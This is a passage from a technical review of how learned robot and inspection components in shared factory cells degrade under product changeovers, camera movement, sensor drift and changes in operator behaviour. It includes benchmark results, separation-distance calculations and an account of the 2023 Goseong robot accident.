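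The same weakness matters in wireless security. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) points out that a classifier with a fixed list of transmitters will mistake an intruder's for whichever legitimate one it most resembles. Research on open-set recognition tries to solve this problem. According to *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (2026), early methods modelled the extremes of each known class statistically and rejected anything beyond them, and later ones modified neural networks' outputs to allow for unknown classes.

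Some factories can avoid the open list. *Catalogue Photography as a Cold Start* (2026) describes a line for milling tools on which each pallet carries one type of tool, and the order sheet lists that type before the camera takes a picture. The software then only has to check whether the tool looks enough like the expected one. Requiring a part ordered as red to score at least 3 for red would stop both new parts in the table above. This rule relies on the order sheet, so it gives no protection if somebody loads the wrong pallet and its tools look nearly the same as the ones ordered.

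*CALIPER* (2026) presents a method that enrols new classes of similar-looking industrial parts from a few example pictures, without retraining. On a robot arm, the method correctly identified 17 of 18 parts, although the arm had no gripper and only moved above each part. Somebody still has to know that a new part has arrived before enrolling it.

### Product changeovers and inspection

An anomaly detector has no list of classes, but it does learn what a sound product looks like. *On-Device Continual Learning for Unsupervised Visual Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Manufacturing* (Ren, Köhle and colleagues, 2025), a study from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, measured how a changeover affects such a detector. The researchers mounted a camera above a holder with five positions and filled it with workpieces of five shapes, which allowed more than 50,000 layouts. They trained PatchCore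 on 117 pictures, each of a different layout, and tested it on 35 other layouts.

The AUROC was 0.535, hardly better than random scores. The light, the camera and the positions stayed the same, and the new layouts used the same five shapes, so rearranging familiar shapes was enough to make the detector nearly useless. Its area under the precision-recall curve, another common measure, was higher at 0.829, but random scores also do well on this measure when most of the test pictures show defects. Here each layout had one normal picture and several defective ones.

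The detector's AUROC recovered to 0.890 after it learned from one normal picture of each new layout, and to 0.992 when the team added slightly sharpened and blurred copies. This is encouraging for stations with fixed lighting and positions. It is weaker evidence for other stations, because the normal pictures of each layout were almost identical, so the detector was barely tested on ordinary variation. Someone also has to check that each picture shows only sound parts, or the detector will learn a defect as normal.

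Products can also change without a changeover. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) notes that yarn lots and dye batches vary, so a carpet's normal appearance drifts, and recommends renewing the reference pictures on a schedule. The standard for accepting a part sometimes depends on the part. In *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025), a network had learned to associate certain surface irregularities with defects, but inspectors had accepted a slightly worn cast component with those irregularities. More pictures of the old components would not have corrected this error.

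### An old movement on a new part

A vision-language-action model can fail on a new combination of part and task even when it recognizes the part. Tsagkas and colleagues tested this on a small real robot arm. In each of four scenarios, they demonstrated one skill on one object and a second skill on another, then asked the robot to perform each skill on the other object. In one scenario, the demonstrated skills were turning a carrot by 90 degrees and moving a banana back by 5 cm. Each run could earn one point for choosing the right object, one for making the right movement and one for completing the task.

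π0.5's score fell from 95.8% on the demonstrated pairs to 38.2% on the swapped pairs, and OTTER's fell from 93.8% to 30.6%. Both models usually went to the right object and then repeated the movement they had learned for it, so a robot told to turn the banana moved it back instead. The researchers' own w²VLA, which processes the object's location and the choice of skill separately, scored 91.7%. Each policy made only six attempts per combination, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

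In a shared cell, an arm that smoothly completes the wrong movement is worse than one that does not move, because the operator knows the instruction and expects a different movement.

Even w²VLA had trouble with new shapes. When the researchers replaced two of the objects with unfamiliar ones such as a soda can, the model performed the requested skill every time, but the rate of completed tasks fell by 16.7%. They attribute all these failures to geometry, since a robot cannot pick up a bottle exactly as it picks up a mug.

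### Changes of colour, texture and size

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tests two policies on 28 simulated tasks for one or two robot arms, under 19 kinds of change. These include changes to the colour, texture and size of the object that the robot handles, and of the object that receives it, such as a rack. The policies were π0.5 and ACT, which is much smaller and had no prior training. Morgan, Oh and colleagues trained both on 100 demonstrations per task without these changes, then ran each task 200 times under each change.

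Visual changes, including changes to colour, texture, table, background, light and camera, lowered ACT's success by about 29% on average. They lowered π0.5's by about 8% on one-arm tasks and 10% on two-arm tasks. Morgan and colleagues suspect that π0.5 benefits from its earlier training on web images and from its larger image encoder, which has about 400 million parameters compared with about 11 million in ACT. ACT still did better when nothing changed, although neither policy succeeded often enough for production. Its average success was 29.2% on one-arm tasks and 44.5% on two-arm tasks, against 21.2% and 12.6% for π0.5.

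Changing the size of the handled object did no harm on average and sometimes helped, because a larger banana is easier to scoop up. This probably doesn't hold in a factory, where a larger part may not fit the gripper or the fixture. Random starting positions did more harm, lowering the success of π0.5 by 12.9% with one arm and 51.4% with two.

A new package usually changes colour, texture and size together. Colosseum V2 therefore includes a condition that applies all its changes at once, which Morgan and colleagues rank among the hardest for a model. Fei and colleagues' findings on pairs of changes are a reason not to estimate the effect of new packaging by adding up results for single changes.

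### What happens when a camera moves

Suppose a camera hangs one metre above a belt and points straight down. For the robot to reach a part, its software has to convert the part's position in the picture into a position on the belt, which requires the camera's exact position. Engineers measure this once, in a procedure called calibration.

If somebody then pushes the camera 2 cm sideways, every computed position is wrong by 2 cm. If the camera tilts by one degree, the error is about 1.7 cm near the centre of the picture. If it rises by 5 cm, a part in the centre still appears in the right place, but a part 30 cm from the centre appears to be only about 28.6 cm away (30/1.05). A technician who checks the cell with one part in the middle of the belt would not detect this change in height.

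Tilting a camera causes larger position errors at greater distances. A camera that detects people from three metres away misplaces them by about 5 cm for each degree of tilt, so a protective distance that relies on it may be too short by that much.

Cameras can move without an accident. *AnchorHEC* (2026) lists remounting and vibration among the reasons for a new calibration. *Checkerboard No More* (2026) notes that a one-time calibration becomes invalid "without notice" when the camera moves. Its method re-estimates the camera's position in every frame from the visible shape of the robot. In 25 trials, the camera was displaced by 6 to 55 cm, and in 23 of them the error fell below 3 cm within four frames. That would prevent the worst errors, but an error of 3 cm is still enough to make the robot miss a small part.

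A learned policy may have no calibration to correct. If all its demonstrations come from one camera position, it learns to link a part's place in the picture directly to a movement. Tsagkas and colleagues give this as the reason w²VLA fell from 88.6% to 9.8% under the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus. Changed light on the same benchmark lowered its score by less than two points. Under the same camera changes, π0.5 fell from 96.9% to 72.0%.

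Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* that policies often infer the camera's position from the fixed background. Rearranging the workspace may therefore worsen such a policy's performance even if nobody has touched the camera. Jiang and colleagues restored performance by giving the policy the camera's position and orientation as an input. In a factory, that input would have to come from a calibration, which can go out of date.

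The effect is just as strong on real robots. In *ViewPACT*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four real-world tasks from changed viewpoints. A policy trained from a single viewpoint succeeded in 3.1% of runs, the best existing alternative in 30.6%, and their method in 68.1%. Their method trains the policy to work out where the gripper and the relevant objects are relative to the camera. *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization* (2026) compared a policy trained from one camera angle with one trained across a range of 40 degrees, and found that the first degraded sharply as soon as the camera left its training position. The drop was clearest in tasks that involve contact, where a small error in the picture is enough to spoil the movement.

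*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) compares moving the camera before a task with moving it during one. Some policies failed when the camera moved during the task, although they could solve the same task when they started from the new view. A test that moves the camera only between runs would miss these failures.

### Raising the cameras by five centimetres

*M-WAM* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes an unusually direct comparison between a moved camera and dim light. It retests five policies that had similar success in a simulator called RoboTwin 2.0, once with all cameras 5 cm higher and once with image brightness cut to 30%. The table shows success rates, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

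| Policy | Unchanged | Cameras 5 cm higher | Brightness at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 91.8% | 52.6% (−39.2) | 80.5% (−11.4) |
| Motus | 87.8% | 41.5% (−46.4) | 76.1% (−11.7) |
| LingBot-VA | 92.2% | 35.7% (−56.5) | 85.1% (−7.1) |
| ImageWAM | 93.4% | 47.6% (−45.8) | 86.4% (−7.0) |
| M-WAM | 93.1% | 86.5% (−6.6) | 87.0% (−6.1) |

Moving the camera by 5 cm reduced the four older policies' performance by three to eight times as much as cutting the brightness by 70%. The brightness test was mild, since it only scaled the pixel values. Even so, people would notice if a hall lost that much light, but they could easily overlook a camera that had moved by 5 cm.

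M-WAM, the new model, learns to predict how points in the scene will move in three dimensions. It receives colour pictures and a 3D position for every pixel, computed from depth readings. Wu and colleagues recalculated the calibration used for these positions after raising the cameras, so M-WAM's loss of 6.6 points applies to a move that somebody has noticed and measured. If a camera were knocked and nobody noticed, the old calibration would still be in use, and the loss could be larger.

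The advantage over ImageWAM also depends on the test. On the camera changes of LIBERO-Plus, the two models were nearly equal, at 81.0% and 80.8%. Other models can also avoid large losses. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports that π0.5 lost 16 points at unfamiliar camera positions in RoboTwin 2.0, while the paper's own model lost less than one. Both had four camera views, and the cameras were displaced differently than in the test by Wu and colleagues, so the figures do not show which model would do best in a given cell.

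### Slow drift

Wear changes a sensor's readings gradually, so it is harder to notice than a knocked camera, which produces a sudden change that somebody might connect with the knock. Suppose that a distance sensor drifts by 0.02 mm a day, and that its average reading normally varies by 0.2 mm from one day to the next. The daily drift is only a tenth of the normal variation, so no single day looks abnormal, but after 250 working days the error is 5 mm. A technician who measured the same reference part every week and compared the result with the value from commissioning would see a difference of 1 mm by day 50, five times the normal variation.

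Heat and mechanical stress have a similar effect on pairs of cameras that measure depth. *RoboCap* (2026) describes a device for recording training data from a person's viewpoint and examines the calibration of 150 such devices in use. At a distance of 0.65 m, an error of one pixel between the two pictures shifts the measured depth by about 1 cm. In stereo vision, the depth error grows with the square of the distance, so at 1.3 m a one-pixel error would shift the measured depth by about 4 cm.

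*On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (Jourdan, Sen and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of how such drift affects learned models. The team used 13,910 measurements from an industrial test rig with 16 gas sensors, recorded over 36 months. The models had to identify which of six gases was present. The team trained them on a random half of the data from the first ten months, checked them on the other half and tested them on the remaining 26 months.

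Accuracy fell sharply for every type of model. The check on the first ten months had not revealed this problem, because the random split put the same sensor condition into both halves. The models' confidence at first closely matched their share of correct answers, but the gap widened for all models as the sensors aged, though least for random forests, which average many decision trees. A confidence threshold like CORAL's therefore becomes less effective as the sensors age, when lower accuracy makes it more necessary.

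A gas rig differs greatly from a robot cell, but more recent data come from actual production. In *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), some of them from Samsung, studied two sets of semiconductor wafers. Their models estimate a dimension of each wafer from the etching machine's sensor data, because measuring every wafer directly is slow and expensive. The team sorted the wafers by date and used the first 30% for training and tuning, the next 10% for testing and the last 60% for a final test.

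In the first set, the typical error of the four fixed models was seven to eight times as large on the last wafers as on the earlier test wafers. The earlier test, which covered about 90 wafers, did not reveal this because an abrupt change came later. In the second set, the error hardly rose, but three of the four fixed models had already done worse on the earlier test than a constant guess at the average would have.

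Choi and colleagues also built a model that corrects itself after every wafer. On the last wafers of the first set, its error was about a sixth of the fixed models' error. In the second set its error was still lower than theirs, but by a much smaller margin. The experiment supplied the true measurement after each prediction, but factories usually measure only a sample of wafers, so the correction would be slower in practice.

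Recalibrating a worn sensor does not always help a learned component. If engineers trained the component with the sensor in good condition, recalibration restores the kind of readings it was trained on. If they trained or updated it on readings from the worn sensor, recalibration suddenly changes its input, much as the return of the lamps did at CORAL. The safety file should therefore record the state of each sensor at the time of training.

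### A comparison of 22 disturbances

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested many of these conditions on the same set of seven vision-language-action models. Each model attempted 40 simulated tasks under 22 disturbances at three levels of severity, with five runs for each combination. Including the undisturbed runs, there were 93,800 runs in total. The disturbances affected the camera images, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own position, its movements, or the objects in the scene.

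Without disturbance, the models' success rates were between 79% and 97%. With it, they fell to between 40% and 63% on average. Occlusion reduced success the most. With 10%, 20% or 40% of the picture covered, the models kept on average only a third of their normal success. In a cell, the operator's arm or the gripper can easily cover that much. Errors in the measured position of the gripper had the second-largest effect, with the models keeping 39% of their normal success. These errors had a typical size of 1, 3 or 5 cm, which is large for an industrial arm. They were also random, whereas a worn joint tends to err in one direction.

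The results for motion blur show why a test at one severity can mislead. The table gives success rates for five of the models.

| Model | No disturbance | Average of all disturbances | Mild blur | Medium blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 64.5% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 63.0% | 63.5% | 53.0% |
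| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 56.0% | 26.5% | 2.0% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Under strong blur, π0.5 fails almost every time and TBD-VLA is unaffected, but a test with only mild blur would show them as equally good. UniVLA fails as soon as there is any blur, but a test with only strong blur would show no difference between it and π0.5. In a real cell, a faster belt or a dimmer lamp could increase blur enough to change π0.5's success rate from that in the first column of blur results to that in the last.

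Success without disturbance predicts these differences poorly. GR00T-N1.7 and another model, AVA-VLA, both reached 95.0% without disturbance but averaged 57.4% and 49.7% under it. A third model, CogACT, scored slightly lower without disturbance, at 94.0%, and averaged 58.3% under it. Even so, the two best and the two worst models were the same with and without disturbance. The results were more surprising in single conditions, such as strong blur, where the best model overall failed.

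The size of the overall drop is uncertain. Very light image noise, slight compression and a small change in brightness, which a person would hardly see, each lowered π0.5's success rate from 97% to about 74%. Stronger changes in brightness did not lower it further. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, changed light lowered the same model's success rate by about one point. Its success rate also rose from 75.5% with one irrelevant object on the table to 93.0% with five, a difference too large to be chance. Chen and colleagues do not explain the loss at the mildest settings. Some other difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs may have lowered the scores, so the comparison between mild, medium and strong settings is more trustworthy than the fall from the undisturbed rate.

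The averages also give each disturbance the same weight, as Chen and colleagues point out. No factory faces every disturbance equally. In a cell with a well-protected camera and a slow network, blur would matter far less than delayed commands, which reduced the success of all seven models as the delay grew.

### What the simulations leave out

Morgan and colleagues checked part of Colosseum V2 on a real arm, with one ACT policy, five tasks and seven conditions. The simulated success rates explained about half of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.49). The fitted line was

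simulated rate = 0.86 × real rate + 15.1,

in percentage points. The simulation was thus too optimistic on average, and most of all where the real robot did worst. A real rate of 10% corresponds to a simulated rate of about 24%. Some of the scatter is chance, because each real rate comes from only 20 trials. Relative losses agreed better. After the team divided each rate by the rate without any change, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 points on average. That is good enough to show which changes deserve attention, but too coarse to support a failure rate in a safety case.

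Colosseum V2 treats objects as rigid and does not model uncertain friction or surfaces that stick and then slip. A new part often differs from the old one in these respects. A carton with a glossy coating may look almost the same to the camera as the old carton but slide out of the gripper. LIBERO-MOR varies mass and friction by up to a factor of two, but its 40 tasks involve bowls, mugs and soup cans, and it applies only one disturbance at a time.

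Wu and colleagues also tested M-WAM on a real two-armed robot, without moving the cameras. It succeeded in 28 of 60 trials, twice the rate of the best alternative but about half its rate in simulation. The real tasks differed from the simulated ones, so the switch from simulation to a real robot explains only part of the drop.

The simulations also don't show how sensors age. Each run lasts a few hundred steps at most and starts with sensors in a condition the researchers chose. A simulation can show how a policy performs with a sensor that is 5 mm out, but finding out how long a particular sensor takes to reach that error requires measurements in the factory.

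## Operators who move and work differently from what was assumed

The safeguards in a shared cell depend on assumptions about the people who will work in it, though engineers rarely write all of these assumptions down. For example, an integrator who sets a protective distance has to decide how fast a person might walk towards the arm. If people later behave differently, the distance may be too short even though the lamps, parts and cameras have not changed.

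### What a design assumes about people

The table lists six common assumptions, with an ordinary way for each to fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and direction of approach | A worker who is behind on a target hurries, or takes a shortcut past the back of the cell | The person covers more ground before the arm stops, or arrives where the sensors have a poor view |
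| Posture | A worker kneels to pick up a dropped part | A detector trained on standing people misses the worker |
| Clothing | The factory hands out new uniforms in the colour of the floor | A camera-based detector loses the person against the background |
| Number of people | An experienced operator trains a new one, or a technician joins them | One person hides another from the camera |
| Order of work | A worker who knows the job well reaches for the next part early | Hands enter a space that the designers expected to be empty |
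| Response to warnings | After hundreds of harmless warnings, a worker stops stepping back | A safeguard that relies on the person's retreat no longer works |

Clothing can determine whether a sensor recognizes a person at all. Adigun and colleagues include the colour contrast between operator and background among their domain features. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, proposed that robots keep a shorter distance from automated vehicles than from people, and tested thermal cameras to tell the two apart. The cameras could detect a person up to 4 metres away, but clothes, helmets and masks weaken the heat signal, which is clear only on bare skin. Such a system might mistake a worker in a thick jacket, gloves and a mask for a vehicle and apply the shorter distance.

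Body size also matters, especially for power and force limiting. Eder and colleagues note that the force of a contact, its duration and the part of the body involved vary greatly from person to person, and suggest that a robot may need to be calibrated for each operator. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body and requires a specific assessment of contact with the head or face. An arm that would brush a tall operator's shoulder could hit a shorter colleague in the face, so a change of staff can invalidate a force measurement even if the robot moves the same way.

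The 2025 edition also requires more of these assumptions to be documented. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the handbook for a cell with speed and separation monitoring must now state the number of persons and the stopping distances. The risk assessment must consider 22 tasks, up from 10, including commissioning, changes to the application and disposal. A supervisor can easily check the stated number of persons on the floor, but it is harder to document or check how early a practised worker reaches for the next part.

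### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

Safety standards require designers to plan for unintended use only if it is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning that it results from readily predictable human behaviour. ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machinery risks, gives examples such as carelessness, reflex reactions when something goes wrong, taking the easiest way to do a job, and pressure to keep the machine running.

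By this test, an integrator has to consider a worker who reaches under the belt to free a jammed part, because both the jam and the worker's impatience are predictable, but probably does not have to consider one who climbs onto the arm for a photograph. Many cases are less clear. Suppose a scanner stops the arm whenever a forklift passes, and the workers eventually cover part of the scanner with cardboard. An integrator who knew about the forklifts could have foreseen a workaround like this, but one who commissioned the cell in a week with little forklift traffic might not have. Calling this misuse also blames the workers, although the underlying fault is that the monitored area extends into a traffic route.

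Asking experienced staff is one way to find out in advance how operators might behave differently from what was assumed. Some researchers search for such behaviour with simulated workers, as in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021).

### The protective distance

In speed and separation monitoring, the protective distance has to cover everything that happens between the moment a person comes too close and the moment the arm stands still. Himmelsbach and colleagues give the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots:

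S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here S_h is the distance the person travels until the arm has stopped, S_r is the distance the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C is an allowance for reach, because a hand can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the formula is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2.

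The allowance for reach, C, depends on the sensor. For a light curtain, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives C = 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the curtain's detection capability, roughly the thickness in millimetres of the smallest object it reliably detects. A curtain with a d of 30 needs an allowance of 128 mm.

If the person moves at a constant speed v_h and the robot at v_r until it brakes, then

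S_h = v_h × (T_r + T_s) and S_r = v_r × T_r,

where T_r is the reaction time and T_s is the braking time. The person's term contains both times because the person keeps walking while the arm brakes.

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to brake, and the allowances total 0.20 m. The table also shows what happens if the reaction takes 0.3 seconds, or if the person moves at 2.5 m/s.

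| Part of the distance | Original case | Reaction in 0.3 s | Person at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.64 m | 0.96 m | 1.00 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.30 m | 0.10 m |
| Braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance | 1.09 m | 1.61 m | 1.45 m |

Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the separation needed, because the person and the arm are both still moving at full speed.

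If the integrator had fixed the distance at 1.09 m, it would be too short in both of the other cases, but the collisions would differ. If the arm brakes evenly and the whole allowance is available as extra space, the person moving at 2.5 m/s would run into an arm that has slowed to about 0.2 m/s and stops within a centimetre. Under the same assumptions, the arm in the slow-reaction case would still be moving at almost 0.6 m/s and would travel about 5 cm further after contact. The faster person would hit the arm harder, but the arm that reacts slowly would be more likely to trap a hand against a fixture.

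### The assumed speed

The 1.6 m/s figure is a brisk walking speed. It comes from ISO 13855, a standard on the placement of safeguards, which also specifies 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. When no sensor measures the person's speed, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) uses 1.6 m/s if the person is more than half a metre away and 2.0 m/s at shorter distances. The 1.6 m/s that engineers often describe as the worst case is the worst case only for people who walk, and the 2.5 m/s in the example is only a slow jog.

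Some researchers assume that people move much more slowly. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses a maximum human speed of 0.8 m/s because of the size of the workspace. With a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15 seconds, the person would travel 18 cm before the robot stopped, compared with 37 cm at 1.6 m/s. The lower speed may be realistic for the body of someone standing at a bench, but not necessarily for their hands.

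A system can also measure the person's speed, so that the required distance changes continuously, as *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* explains. But a sensor can measure only the current speed, and the distance has to allow for the person's movement over the next few tenths of a second. The controller in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes, and relies on the allowance C to cover jerkier movements. The allowance may be too small for this. A hand that starts from rest just after the measurement and accelerates at 5 m/s² travels 40 cm in 0.4 seconds, twice the allowance in the example above.

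The machine's side of the formula can also change. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, note that heat, payload, wear and dirt on the sensors affect reaction times, braking and measurement errors. In their example, the required distance rises from 1.90 m to 2.86 m when the reaction takes 60 milliseconds longer, the arm's deceleration falls from 2.0 to 1.2 m/s² and the allowance for sensing grows by 10 cm. The weaker braking accounts for 70 cm of the increase, including 53 cm that the person walks during the extra stopping time. A measured gap of 2.0 m, which met the original requirement, is then 86 cm too short.

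### Learned detection and prediction of movement

The person's travel makes up more than half of the 1.09 m in the example, so engineers who want a faster cell often try to reduce this term or apply it only when a person is present. Bricher and Müller used neural networks to find people in colour and depth images, and in some versions to locate individual body parts. The robot moved fast while people were far away and slowed near them to a speed at which contact would stay within the force limits. This shortened the cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology.

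However, the network's computing time is part of the reaction time. The longest delays occurred when something changed just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system then had to repeat most of its processing steps. A larger network might detect people more reliably but require a longer protective distance because it is slower. Bricher and Müller describe their work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

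In motion prediction, a network uses a person's recent movements to estimate where the body will be over the next few tenths of a second, so designers no longer have to assume that the person might head straight for the arm at 1.6 m/s. Suppose the network predicts that a worker's hand will come at most 15 cm closer in the next 0.4 seconds, and the designers allow another 10 cm for prediction error. The part of the protective distance that covers the person's movement then falls from 0.64 m to 0.25 m, and the total falls from 1.09 m to 0.70 m.

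Suppose the gap is 0.70 m when the worker lunges after a falling part at 1.6 m/s. The arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop, and in that time the worker and the arm together cover 0.89 m, so they collide. The original distance of 1.09 m would have prevented the collision.

The error allowance is therefore crucial. *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) argues that a lower average error in predicted joint positions allows tighter safety margins. This is true for typical movements, but safety depends on the rare large errors. A model could halve its average error by predicting routine reaches better and still make large errors whenever an operator stumbles.

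*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with conformal prediction, a statistical method for bounding a model's errors. In its basic form, engineers run the finished model on n recorded movements not used in training and sort the errors by size. To allow a miss rate of α, they take the error at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. With 999 recordings and a miss rate of 1%, this is the 990th smallest error. They draw a region of that size around each new prediction. The chance that the person's movement leaves the region is at most 1%, provided the new movement comes from the same distribution as the recordings.

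Thumm and colleagues obtained regions 7.6 times smaller in volume than those of model-based predictions, or about half as wide if a region shrinks equally in all directions. They also bound, with 99.999% confidence, the probability of a dangerous failure at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 120 years of continuous operation. They note that this bound is necessary but not sufficient for performance level d, a reliability grade for safety functions, and that it holds "under our test distribution".

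If a worker starts to approach from the other side, or a temporary worker carries parts on one shoulder, the movements may no longer come from the distribution for which the miss rate was calculated. That rate then no longer applies, and the method does not provide a new one. Even if nothing changes, the basic guarantee is an average over all movements, so a system that meets it could still miss one worker with an unusual gait far more often than everyone else.

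Thumm and colleagues therefore add a monitor that detects unfamiliar poses and replaces them with poses from earlier predictions to keep the robot running smoothly. This makes sense for a brief fault in the camera image. But if the pose is unfamiliar because the worker is doing something new, the replacement shows what the model predicted the worker would do. A designer would want a strict time limit on such replacements, after which the system stops the arm or returns to the fixed assumption of 1.6 m/s.

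Unfamiliar movements may be common in practice because training data are often narrow. *PrediFlow* (2025) predicts how people move when they disassemble products with a robot. It was trained on a single custom dataset because large manufacturing datasets of this kind are lacking. Its predictions do not yet influence the robot's plans.

### Learning from habits without relying on them

A factory can also take its workers' habits into account without using predictions to control when the arm stops. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, put a camera in two working cells at two companies and recorded people's positions over several shifts. Each cell had a laser scanner that stopped the robot when someone entered a protective field. A large field lets the robot move fast but can extend into walkways,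 where passers-by repeatedly trigger stops. A small field causes fewer stops but requires a slower robot or harder braking.

The software replayed the recorded movements against several possible fields, counted the stops each would have caused, and weighed the time lost to stops against the time lost to lower speed. For one cell, it proposed reducing the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

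The calculation still used the assumed 1.6 m/s, and a safety engineer had to review each proposal. If the workers' habits change later, the cell should therefore lose time to additional stops but still protect them. Bajrami and colleagues did not test this, and it holds only if the factory adopts the smaller field together with the matching robot speed.

Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, also leave the safety system unchanged. Their network learns from production data how much the safety system is likely to slow the robot during each possible next task, given where the operator is working. The robot then chooses the task with the smallest expected slowdown. If the operator begins to work in a different order, the robot may choose badly and wait more often, but the safety system still slows it down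 when the operator is near. This approach gains less than a shorter protective distance might, but that seems acceptable as long as nobody can say how accurate the predictions will be with next year's staff.

### How people adapt to a robot

Operators' behaviour changes with new staff and new targets, and working with the robot can also change their habits. Adigun and colleagues warn that the inputs to a learned component may shift over time as operators come to rely on its decisions, although they give no measurements.

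A robot's good safety record can lead operators to behave in ways that the safety tests did not cover. For example, a new operator might keep well away from the arm and wait until it stops. After the arm has stopped correctly a thousand times, the same operator may see waiting as a waste of time and start to reach in while it is still moving. The camera then records postures and distances that were rare in the first week, when the integrator probably collected the training data.

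A fault can change an operator's behaviour much faster. At CORAL, the operator had to step in more often after the lamps went out, so any component that tracked the operator's hands would suddenly have received far more pictures of hands over the belt. *Adaptive Interaction Network* models the movements of person and robot together because each responds to the other. This may help with second-to-second adjustments, but a habit that forms over weeks will appear in the training data only if the recordings cover those weeks.

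The recordings by Bajrami and colleagues lasted several shifts, long enough to show where people usually stand but too short to reveal a slow change. A factory could repeat the measurement for months, for example by recording the gap between the robot's arm and the operator's hand whenever an operator reaches in. If the typical gap shrank from 60 cm in the first week to 45 cm in the tenth, the evidence from the first week would no longer describe how operators work.

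Companies that Bajrami and colleagues approached were unsure about data protection, and a long record of each person's movements would probably worry them more. Even the two that took part were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. An outdated assumption about operators may therefore remain in use even after someone has noticed that it is wrong.

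### The death in Goseong

On 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man in his 40s at a vegetable packaging plant in Goseong, South Korea. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the man worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether the machine was working properly. The robot grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

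The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), which cited the Yonhap news agency, reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish the worker from the boxes it was handling. The police soon contradicted this. Kang Jin-gi, who led investigations at the local police station, told reporters that the machine simply put boxes on pallets and was not an advanced robot with artificial intelligence. Another police official said that it was "clearly not" a case of a robot confusing a human with a box, and that security footage indicated that the man had approached the robot carrying a box, which had probably triggered it.

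The accident is therefore not evidence about learned components. If the official was right, the sensor may have worked as intended, because there was a box in front of it. The missing case would then be a person holding the box. Somebody testing a box sensor has an obvious reason to hold a box in front of it, whereas an operator might never do so during normal production.

When CBS News reported on the case, the police were still investigating technical defects, safety problems and possible human error. The report does not mention whether the cell had a fence or a scanner, or whether somebody had switched off a safeguard for the inspection. CBS News also mentions two earlier accidents in South Korea. In March 2023, a robot seriously injured a worker who was examining it at a car parts factory in Gunsan, and in 2022 a robot beside a conveyor belt killed a worker at a milk factory in Pyeongtaek.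 Three accidents are too few to show a pattern, but in two of them the victim was inspecting the robot, and inspectors may have to stand where an operator would not.

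## Finding dangerous conditions before the cell goes into operation

Before start-up, engineers can list how conditions might differ from their assumptions and test the cell under those conditions. They usually test in a simulator, because checking whether the arm stops for a half-hidden hand could injure a real operator. The simulator can only cover conditions that someone has thought of. If the police official's account of the accident in Goseong is right, the missing case was a person carrying a box, which engineers can easily simulate once they have listed it.

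### Listing the uncertainties

Practitioners often rely on intuition and experience with similar systems to identify uncertainties, according to *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models* (Sartaj, Boudjadar et al., 2025). The study, part of the European project RoboSAPIENS, examined whether language models could help.

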